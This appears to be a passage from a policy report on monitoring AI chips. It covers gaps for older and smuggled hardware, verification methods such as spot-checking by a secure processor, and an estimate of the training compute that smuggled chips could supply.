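
Older chips would also remain unmonitored after the new ones were introduced. Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. The number sold is now in the millions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that the unmonitored share would shrink as owners replaced their chips, but the transition would be long.

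Some methods could cover older chips sooner. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a secure processor that sends training work to an ordinary older chip and checks the results by recalculating some steps itself. The secure processor is much slower, so it can check only a few steps, but the older chip's owner doesn't know which ones. Power sensors and network gateways don't depend on the chip's security features either.

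None of these methods would apply to chips that have already been smuggled. If someone pooled the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate and ran them at 40 percent of peak speed for 90 days, the chips would perform about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nine times the reporting threshold BIS proposed in 2024.
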